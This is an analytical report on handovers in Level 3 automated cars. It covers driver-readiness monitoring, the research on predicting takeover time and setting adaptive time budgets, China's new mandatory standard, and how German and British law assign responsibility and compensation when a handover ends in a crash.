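The amount of data needed is not very large. To be 95% confident that fewer than one handover in 1,000 goes badly wrong, an investigator needs about 3,000 handovers in a row without a serious failure. These should be unplanned, because routine handovers at motorway exits are weak evidence about emergencies. If one request in 50 is unplanned, the investigator needs 150,000 requests in total, which 750 owners would generate in a year at 200 each.

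## Can a car tell whether its driver is ready?

A car can usually detect that its driver is awake and facing forward. It is less able to tell whether the driver's hands and feet are free, and no sensor directly measures whether the driver understands the traffic. Predicting how long a particular driver will need to take over is even harder. In one simulator experiment at Delft, the best model was off by almost a second on average, even with information that a real car would not have.

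### From eyelids to readiness

Driver monitoring usually starts with a small camera pointed at the driver's face, with infrared light so that it also works at night. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth in each image and uses them to calculate how far the eyelids are open, which way the head faces and roughly where the eyes are pointing. A camera with a wider view can also follow the arms and upper body, and sensors in the steering wheel detect grip. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, list further signals that researchers use, including heart rate, breathing, sweating and brain activity. Steering and pedal movements are less useful before a takeover, because they mostly show how people drive once they are in control.

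The software has to follow the signals over time, for instance by measuring how long each eye closure lasts, because closed eyes in a single image may just be a blink. It then compares the pattern with fixed thresholds, or with recordings that people have labelled, and classifies the driver as, for example, drowsy or distracted. Errors can occur at every step. A driver reading a tablet in their lap looks down, which lowers the eyelids, so the software may mistake reading for dozing.

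Readiness also depends on what the driver has to do. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* credits Marberger and others with expressing this as a subtraction:

margin = time budget − time the driver needs for a safe takeover

The camera's view of a driver could be identical whether or not the driver has enough time to take over. A driver who needs eight seconds has enough time if the motorway exit is 14 seconds away, but not if a load falls off a truck four seconds ahead.

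### Awake, free to act and aware of the traffic

To take over well, a driver must be awake, physically free to act and aware of the surrounding traffic. UN Regulation 157 treats a driver as available if the car has recently detected two signs, such as blinking and a conscious movement. During a handover, the car must also check that the driver is attentive, which mainly means looking ahead or at the mirrors. The table compares these signs with what a driver needs.

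| Sign | Awake? | Free to act? | Aware of the traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Yes, but drowsy people blink too | No evidence | No evidence |
| Eye closure | Long closures suggest sleep | No evidence | No evidence |
| Conscious head or body movement | Yes | Very little evidence | No evidence |
| Using a control only the driver can reach | Yes | One hand was free | No evidence |
| Holding the wheel and looking ahead | Usually | Hands yes, feet unknown | Shows where the driver is looking, not what they have understood |

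The availability signs therefore mostly show whether the driver is awake, and they can miss the after-effects of sleep. A driver who has just woken from sound sleep has open eyes and moves normally, but may have trouble keeping to the lane for the next three minutes. A car could allow for this by recording how long the driver's eyes were shut before the takeover request.

False alarms are another difficulty, because few drivers are asleep at any given moment. Suppose, with invented figures, that one driver in 1,000 is asleep, and that a monitor detects 95% of sleeping drivers but also flags 1% of those who are awake. In 100,000 checks, it would flag 95 sleeping drivers and 999 awake ones, so about ten warnings in eleven would be false. If the false alarm rate were cut to 0.1%, about half the warnings would still be false. Drivers who get many false warnings may learn to ignore them or look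 for ways to defeat the monitor, so a carmaker can't just make it as sensitive as possible.

Cameras can partly show whether the driver is free to act, if the carmaker puts them in the right places. A camera aimed only at the driver's face would have detected nothing wrong with the Swedish test-track participant who had both feet up on the seat. A wider camera could have shown the phone and notebook she was using, and perhaps her feet, and the car could have given her more time to take over.

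Awareness of the traffic is the hardest to measure. A driver who is forty minutes into a film, with a tablet on their lap and the car travelling at 130 km/h, passes the availability test because they laugh, blink and shift in the seat. They are awake and, apart from the tablet, free to act, but they do not know that a van is coming up in the left-hand lane.

The car now issues a takeover request. This driver will probably be holding the wheel and looking ahead within two seconds, if they respond like the distracted drivers Zeeb and colleagues studied. By then the car has travelled 72 metres and can classify the driver as attentive, although they have not yet looked in the mirror.

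A more demanding monitor could do better with data the car already records. The car's outward sensors track the van and its inward camera tracks the driver's gaze, so software could check whether the driver has looked in the left-hand mirror since the van appeared there. Azimi and colleagues cite eye-tracking research which found that drivers who looked more at the road and relevant objects before a takeover were more aware of the situation. But a glance alone proves little, since people can look at a van without judging its speed.

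Such a check makes most sense after the request. If the car applied it beforehand, it would have to treat everyone watching a film as unavailable, and the driver would have to supervise again. The tired drivers in the UDV experiment took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and speedometer, so a car that waited for a mirror check during the handover would often have to keep driving for longer than the ten-second minimum. That is reasonable on the way to an exit, but a car with a serious fault may not be able to keep going that long.

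### How well models predict takeovers

Many researchers try to predict how many seconds a driver will need to take over, rather than sorting drivers into ready and unready. Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis at Delft, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describes several attempts. Du, Zhou and others used gaze, heart rate and skin conductance, and found that average heart rate and short bursts of sweating were among the most informative signals. Rangesh and others trained a neural network to predict the time continuously from the behaviour of drivers' eyes, hands and feet. Yoon, Lee and Ji based their predictions on the physical, visual and mental demands of the non-driving task. Their predictions were generally shorter than the real takeover times, which is more dangerous than overestimating because a car relying on them could give the driver too little time.

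Some of the reported accuracies are less impressive than they sound. According to Liang, a model by Pakdamanian and others correctly sorted 93% of takeovers into three groups: under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds, and over 7 seconds. But the middle group spans four seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 144 metres in that time. Ayoub and others predicted takeover times with an average error of 0.5 seconds, but they were predicting the averages of published experiments, which vary far less than the times of individual drivers.

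Liang predicted individual takeovers, which is closer to what a car would have to do. The data covered 479 takeovers, after exclusions, from the Delft simulator experiment with 57 drivers. One model used 13 characteristics of the driver, such as age, driving skill and trust in automation. Another used only the driver's spare capacity, meaning how capable they felt minus how demanding the takeover seemed. A third used both.

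| Information used | Average error | Variation in takeover time explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

An average error of 0.94 seconds may sound good, but takeover times in this experiment did not vary much to begin with. The best model had a typical error of 1.215 seconds on a measure that gives large errors extra weight (the root mean square). From the share of variation explained, it is possible to work out roughly how well a model would have done by predicting the same average time for everyone:

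1.215 ÷ √(1 − 0.137) ≈ 1.31 seconds

All the information about the driver therefore reduced the typical error by only about a tenth of a second, or 7%.

Liang also reports a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and average takeover time. When Liang sorted the takeovers into eight bands of spare capacity, the average time fell by about a third of a second for each point on the scale, except for a slight rise in the highest band. Individual times varied widely within each band, and for single takeovers the correlation between predicted and actual time was only about 0.4. The lower figure is the relevant one because a car has to deal with the individual driver in its seat.

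The spare capacity scores came from a questionnaire that drivers filled in after each takeover, so a car could not have them when it issues the request. It would have to estimate spare capacity from cameras and other sensors, which would add errors.

A carmaker also needs to know how a model performs with drivers who were not in its training data. Liang split the takeovers at random, using 80% to train the models and 20% to test them. Because each person did nine takeovers, almost everyone in the test data was also in the training data. A stricter test would leave some drivers out of the training data entirely, but Liang does not report one. The overlap probably did not inflate the results much, because the 13 characteristics nearly identify each person yet explained only 1% of the variation. It could inflate results more for models that use heart rate or gaze, because resting heart rates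 and viewing habits differ from one person to another.

Liang's exclusion of 16 takeovers may matter more. In these, the driver either resumed control before the request or forgot to press the button that activated manual driving. Removing them was reasonable, because their takeover times would have been misleading. But drivers who forget the button are among those a monitoring system most needs to anticipate, and a model trained without such cases cannot learn to predict them.

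### Whether the hazard matters more than the driver

In July 2026 Azimi and colleagues reported that the type of hazard, which they call context, was the main influence on how people took over. They recruited 38 licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, at Villanova University. Each participant faced a crashed or stopped car in the left lane and a pedestrian who walked into the road, all in a simulator. Before each takeover, they had no task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task.

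With no task, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crash, measured from their first driving input until they had stopped or got past. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at 3.3 m/s² on average compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crash. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed these results.

This is good evidence that a car should take the hazard into account when it estimates how much time a driver needs. It does not show that the hazard matters more than signals from the driver, because Azimi and colleagues did not test how well those signals predicted a takeover. They measured sweating, heartbeat and brain activity to see how these changed between conditions.

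The experiment also provides little evidence about watching films or using phones, because both tasks it tested left the driver's eyes and hands free. The researchers recorded the car's movements only once a second, too coarsely to measure takeover time, and their results do not include it. The pedestrian scene always came before the crash scene, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the crash scene. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a careful driver may take time to see where a pedestrian is going.

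The bodily signals were hard to interpret. Drivers had about five bursts of sweating per drive when they had no task, but only two during the memory task and three during the conversation. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to happen may be stressful in itself, or that drivers put the task aside to watch the road. A simpler possibility is that the periods without a task were longer, since the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly. But drivers rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having no task, which fits the researchers' explanation better. Either way, a car that treated every burst of sweating as a sign of overload could easily be wrong about its driver's state.

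Getting usable signals was also a problem. The wristband failed to record for four of the 38 participants, and the brain measurements from nine were unusable because the team collected them incorrectly. This happened in a laboratory with researchers present, but private owners will have nobody to check the sensors. That is one reason to prefer a camera that needs no cooperation from the driver.

### Adaptive time budgets

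If a car could predict how long its driver needs to take over, it could add a buffer for the manoeuvre and issue the takeover request when that much time remained before the limit. For a driver holding a phone, with a predicted takeover time of 5 seconds and a buffer of 5.3 seconds, the request would come 10.3 seconds before the limit, or 372 metres at 130 km/h.

*Adaptive Time Budgets* argues against giving every driver a very long warning instead, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and stop paying attention. It cites an experiment with two-stage warnings in which people liked a seven-second gap between the stages but turned back to their other task more when the gap was nine seconds.

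The Delft researchers based their proposal on the same 57 drivers. After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Nobody had crashed, but they generally wanted more than the seven seconds they got. Those who took longer to respond also wanted longer budgets:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds after their first input had the smoothest and safest takeovers, and felt the least at risk. The researchers conclude that a buffer of about that length is best, but they never varied it. Every driver had seven seconds in total, so a driver had a six-second buffer only by responding within a second. Quick responders may drive better for other reasons, such as skill or an easier traffic scene, and giving a slow responder six seconds might not have the same effect. Li and others, whose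 work the paper also describes, gave people different buffers, from three to six seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and people preferred four seconds.

The proposed rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. At 130 km/h it works out as follows:

| Predicted takeover time | Time budget | Distance before the limit |
|---|---|---|
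| 2 s | 8.35 s | 302 m |
| 3 s | 9.35 s | 338 m |
| 4 s | 9.30 s | 336 m |
| 6 s | 11.30 s | 408 m |

Oddly, the rule gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds a total of 8.4 seconds, almost a second less than a driver with a predicted time of 3 seconds. The predictions are off by nearly a second on average, so many drivers would fall on the wrong side of this cutoff. A carmaker could easily smooth out the drop, but it shows how closely the rule follows the preferences of one group in one scene.

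In a first check, the rule matched the time budgets drivers said they preferred better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But most people had already said seven seconds was too short, so a fixed nine seconds might have done about as well as the rule. The researchers also checked the rule against the preferences of the same drivers they had used to derive it, and none of those drivers ever experienced an adaptive budget. In this work, the researchers have not tested whether adaptive budgets make takeovers safer.

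Better predictions cannot solve the problem of sudden hazards, such as a car cutting in, which the Delft team excludes from its proposal. Under UN rules, a system that drives at 130 km/h must detect hazards at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. Even for someone who responds in one second, the proposed rule requires 7.35 seconds, or 265 metres. So a car that first detects a hazard at 150 metres has no time to adapt and must deal with the hazard itself.

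At the other extreme, a planned handover at 130 km/h already gives the driver at least 14.5 seconds before the exit. The proposed rule would require more time only if the predicted takeover time were above nine seconds. For most awake drivers, adaptive time budgets could therefore help mainly with events between these extremes, such as roadworks or heavy rain that the car learns about from a map service or other vehicles.

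Driver monitors could help much more with a sleeping driver than with an awake one. The difference between a driver who needs two seconds to take over and one who needs four is small and hard to predict, but a sleeping driver may need a minute or longer, and a camera has a fair chance of detecting closed eyes. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 2.2 km in a minute. If the exit is known in advance, the car could start waking the driver well before reaching it and keep control until the driver has been awake for a while. This would take a fairly simple monitor and a generous fixed time allowance, without predicting takeover time to the second.

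### China's monitoring requirement

From 1 July 2027, Level 3 cars in China will have to monitor the driver's ability to take over. The requirement is part of GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the NewlyPossible.org wiki, dates the standard to 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry published it on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

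The standard's general benchmark is similar to that of Regulation 157. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control. Makers must tell users what the system can and cannot do and what users are responsible for, in the manual, on the car's displays and on websites.

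The 2024 Chinese standard that GB 44721-2026 replaces already had a clause on monitoring the driver, but that standard was only a recommendation. IGARR's *China* (2026), a list of changes published in March while the new standard was still a draft, places the revised technical requirements for monitoring takeover capability in Appendix A and additional requirements for Level 3 systems on expressways in Appendix B.

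The duty's effect will depend on the criteria in Appendix A. Lin (2026) gives the most detailed report of the ministry's announcement in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 systems must have driver takeover monitoring"). The article describes the duty but does not specify which signs count, how long a driver may go without showing any, or how soon the car must give a warning. According to EVMagz, the draft would require sensors and biometric systems to ensure that the driver was alert and present. If the final criteria require no more than that, the driver watching a film would pass in China, as under the UN rules.

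"Takeover capability" could mean much more than being alert and present. A strict reading would also require the driver to have free hands and feet, and even to be able to understand the traffic in the time available. Carmakers could use existing cameras to check the position of hands and feet, but the prediction research gives them no dependable way to measure understanding before a takeover.

Approval will also depend on how inspectors test the monitor. Lin reports that they will examine the maker's safety processes and the car's safety file, and that independent laboratories will then run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. A laboratory can easily check that the car reacts when a test driver closes their eyes or leaves the seat. To find out whether the monitor detects people who cannot take over, the laboratory would have to test many ordinary drivers, including tired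 ones, and compare the monitor's result for each driver with how that person then drove.

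## Who is responsible when a handover fails?

Under German law, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car remains the driver even while the system drives. Britain's new law will instead protect that person from prosecution for how the car drives, but the protection normally ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. Neither law settles who is to blame for a crash in the first few seconds after a handover, when people tend to drive worst.

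### The German driver may look away but remains the driver

Sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, after a change to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. According to the Bundestag's research service, Level 3 driving before that was unlawful or at least legally doubtful.

Under section 1b of the Act, in the current wording reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe in *§§ 1 - 6g*, drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay receptive enough to take over at any time. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or ought to notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

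Under Section 1a(4), anyone who activates the system and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even if they are not steering by hand. The reinsurer Gen Re concluded in 2017 that this person also remains responsible.

The car must signal the need to take over with a "sufficient time reserve", and the maker must give a binding declaration that it does. The Act does not specify how many seconds are sufficient. The German consumer federation (vzbv) had objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) ("Driving automated vehicles with legal certainty") that the draft defined neither a timely request nor intended use.

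Most awake drivers can meet the duty to answer a takeover request. The duty to notice obvious circumstances is reasonable if it covers a burst tyre, which people can feel while reading, but not if it extends to thickening fog or fading lane lines, which a driver would have to keep watching the road to notice. Section 1b sets no separate standard for how well people must drive after taking over, so it makes no allowance for a driver who has only just looked up.

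### The British user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the standby driver a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the car who is in a position to control it while an authorised system is driving. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. For other purposes they still count as the driver, so they need a licence and must be sober.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on how to put the Act into practice, adds that the user-in-charge must be awake and stay in the driving seat. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a takeover request, but not a mobile phone. The phone ban fits the evidence well, since holding a device delayed takeovers by more than a second in the 129-study analysis. The ban does not cover books, though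 holding one might also delay a takeover.

Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers the takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand", as the UN rules do. The "transition period" that follows must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely throughout this period, give another alert when it ends, and handle the situation safely if the person has not responded. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. If the car does not meet that standard, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

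The immunity ends when the transition period ends. After that, the user-in-charge is responsible for how the car drives even if they have not touched the wheel, unless the car fails to deal safely with their lack of response. They can also lose the immunity by tampering with the car so that the system works where it should not.

The length of the transition period therefore determines when criminal responsibility returns to the person, but the Act does not set that length. The Department for Transport describes the period as time to regain situational awareness, and asks whether to set a minimum and whether the period should vary with the situation or the person. In experiments, drivers' steering took roughly eight to forty seconds to settle, so with a ten-second period many drivers would be legally responsible before their steering was steady.

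### What is in force in late 2026

Nobody in Britain can yet rely on this immunity. The sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The government also cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles.

The transport minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft statement on 17 June 2026, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). The consultation covered ten principles and ran until 9 September, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Bourne, 2026). None of the ten deals with the handover itself, and the consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*, leaves safety during the return of control to other parts of the framework.

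Those parts are at an earlier stage. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and the government had not responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviewed progress in mid-2026. The firm's *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes the rules for automated taxi and bus services as the first significant parts of the Act to take effect. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the government's target for the remaining secondary legislation.

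### One crash under both laws

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h when it issues a takeover request. The driver, who has been reading, looks up and grips the wheel after six seconds, and the system hands over control. A stopped car is now 83 metres ahead, three seconds away, and the next lane is full. The driver hesitates and hits it. (Automatic emergency braking would probably soften a real crash, but leave it out here.)

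Braking at 7 m/s², the driver needed 55 metres to stop, so they had to brake hard within about one second of taking the wheel. The system could also have stopped in time by braking at only about 4.6 m/s², which is below the level that UN Regulation 157 treats as an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation might therefore not have allowed the system to delay the handover, even though it was better placed than the driver to avoid the crash.

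In Germany, the person was the driver throughout. If someone is hurt, prosecutors could consider a charge of negligent injury, but they would have to prove that the driver was at fault. Reading was lawful, so it cannot in itself be the fault. A six-second response is not obviously a delay either. The median for people reading magazines in the Southampton experiment was 6.06 seconds, though they had no reason to hurry. That leaves the three seconds of driving, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the driver with someone who had been watching the road all along or with someone who had just looked up from a book, as the law allowed.

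**In Britain**, a driver who takes control stops being a user-in-charge, but section 47(3) of the Act can still protect them. The crash must result from something the car did while it was driving, and not also from the person then driving less well than a careful and competent driver would "in the circumstances". The Department for Transport describes the protection more strictly, as covering cases that careful and competent driving could not have avoided. The Act does not specify whether "the circumstances" include the driver having just been reading a book.

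The result also depends on the timing. The table assumes a ten-second transition period.

| What the driver does | Time of crash after the request | Immunity for the manner of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | 9 s | Yes |
| Takes the wheel at 6 s | 9 s | Only if the car's earlier driving caused the crash and the person's own driving did not fall short |
| Takes the wheel at 6 s | 11 s | Apparently none |
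| Does not respond | 12 s | None, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |

A driver who ignores the request for nine seconds is thus better protected than one who responds after six. This is an odd incentive for someone whose job is to respond, but it should seldom matter in practice, because a working system would normally stop behind the stationary car.

The third row follows from a literal reading of section 48, which removes the immunity for anything that happens after the transition period, with no exception for people who took over on time. A court might read the section more generously. Someone who loses the immunity could still be acquitted of careless driving, because prosecutors must prove that the person drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The immunity matters more for offences such as speeding, where prosecutors need not prove carelessness.

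### Who pays

The people in the stopped car should get compensation in either country. In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of the moving car liable regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated car causes "when driving itself". If the driver caused the crash instead, ordinary motor insurance covers the victims.

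Under German law, drivers cannot use the keeper's strict liability to claim for their own injuries, so without separate cover they would have to pursue somebody else, such as the maker. The British Act of 2018 is more generous, because the insurer must also compensate the person in the driving seat if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer may pay less if that person was partly to blame, for instance by holding a phone.

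The Act may not cover this crash, because the driver was steering when the cars collided. But the Act also covers accidents that an automated car "partly" causes, and the driver could argue that the car created the danger while it was still driving itself. The Department for Transport uses a simpler test: whether the system was active at the time of the collision. The driver had been steering for three seconds by then, so under that test they would have to claim on their own policy, pay the excess and might lose a no-claims discount. They would get nothing for the injury unless they had extra cover.

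An insurer that has paid a claim can try to recover the money from the maker under product liability law. It would have to show that handing control back to the driver three seconds before a collision was a defect, and the maker would reply that the car complied with Regulation 157. In Germany the insurer could also point to the maker's declaration that the car's takeover requests leave a sufficient time reserve.

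### What Mercedes-Benz promised

In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced that it would accept legal responsibility for crashes involving Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. There are two versions of this promise, one broader than the other. *Road & Track* reported the broader one, that Mercedes would accept "full legal responsibility for the vehicle whenever Drive Pilot is active" (quoted in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, 2022).

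The narrow version of Mercedes-Benz's promise to accept liability is better supported. Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged* describes a promise that covers only collisions directly caused by a fault in the company's technology and excludes cases in which the driver has "failed to comply with their duty of care". *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) likewise describes a promise to accept blame if a fault in the system causes an accident, and WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* refers to crashes caused by technological malfunctions.

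The promise would probably not help the driver in the example. Drive Pilot would have been off at the moment of impact, and it would not have malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it issued its request and handed over as designed. Mercedes could also argue that the driver breached their duty of care by braking late. Even where the promise applies, it may add little, because makers are already liable for defective products. According to the article in Carrier Management, the commitment is "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers. A company's promise also cannot protect a driver from prosecution.

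Volvo made an earlier promise in 2015. CarAdvice's *'Very significant': The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars* describes it as accepting some liability, with major exemptions, and mainly for official trials rather than cars on sale.

### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the driver takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at the driver's expense.

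One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand what was happening. The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft and gaps in their training. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them.

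Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the certified equipment has not failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. Much the same applies to Level 3 cars. A car can issue its request, escalate the warning and hand over exactly as Regulation 157 requires, and still leave an unprepared driver three seconds away from a stopped vehicle.

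Elish's road example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The case supports Elish's prediction, but blaming a Level 3 driver is harder to justify because that driver is allowed to look away, whereas the safety driver's job was to watch the road.

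Elish writes that her subject is how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

### Whether immunity and records prevent this

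One reply to Elish is that lawmakers can protect the driver from blame. Britain's Act names a responsible company in advance and gives the user-in-charge an immunity that no airline pilot or Uber safety driver had. Regulation 157's data recorder would show investigators from the start that the car issued its request, that the driver switched the system off six seconds later, and that the collision happened three seconds after that.

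This is a good answer for crashes that happen while the system is driving. It is weaker for the seconds after a handover, when the immunity depends on how well the person drove. The recorder also only has to be accurate to within a second, so a recorded gap of three seconds could really be anywhere from about two to four. At 100 km/h, a driver with two seconds would have had to brake hard immediately, with no time to react, to stop just short of the car. A driver with four seconds would have had about two seconds to react. The same log entry could therefore describe a crash that hardly anybody could have avoided by braking or one that most attentive drivers would have avoided.

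More detailed data would help. The Department for Transport expects future recorders to store sensor readings and the car's movements around the time of a collision, and many cars already have a separate recorder for speed and braking. But the planned rules concern events while the automated system is engaged, so it is uncertain how much the future recorders would store after a handover.

Drivers also need access to the car's data. Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires anyone claiming immunity to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence of both is in the data, which the maker may control. The Act does not require makers to share it with insurers. The government is considering requiring them to do so and to keep the data for 39 months, which would cover the three years people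 have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data.

The scope of any such duty was still under discussion in November 2026. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, a sponsored article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Allchorne (2026) advises insurers to ask only for core data sets where possible. If those data show little more than when the system was on, insurers will be able to tell who was steering but not whether that person had a fair chance of avoiding the crash.

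Elish also points out that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights, a problem that records cannot solve. A driver who remembers holding the wheel when the cars collided may apologise and accept the blame.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as governing motorsport, responded to the UN rules of June 2026 in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also calls for the fallback user's role to be transparent and the same across regulatory frameworks, and warns that even if a car can drive itself, ordinary people may not know how to use it safely.

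Britain's Act follows that principle only until the transition period ends. If the driver has not responded by then, the car drives itself to a stop, but the driver is normally responsible for how it does so. German law departs further from the principle because it treats the person as the driver from the start. The FIA's call for a common role would also require the two countries to agree. Until they do, a British owner who takes a Level 3 car to Germany will have no such immunity there, even though the car and its takeover requests will be the same.
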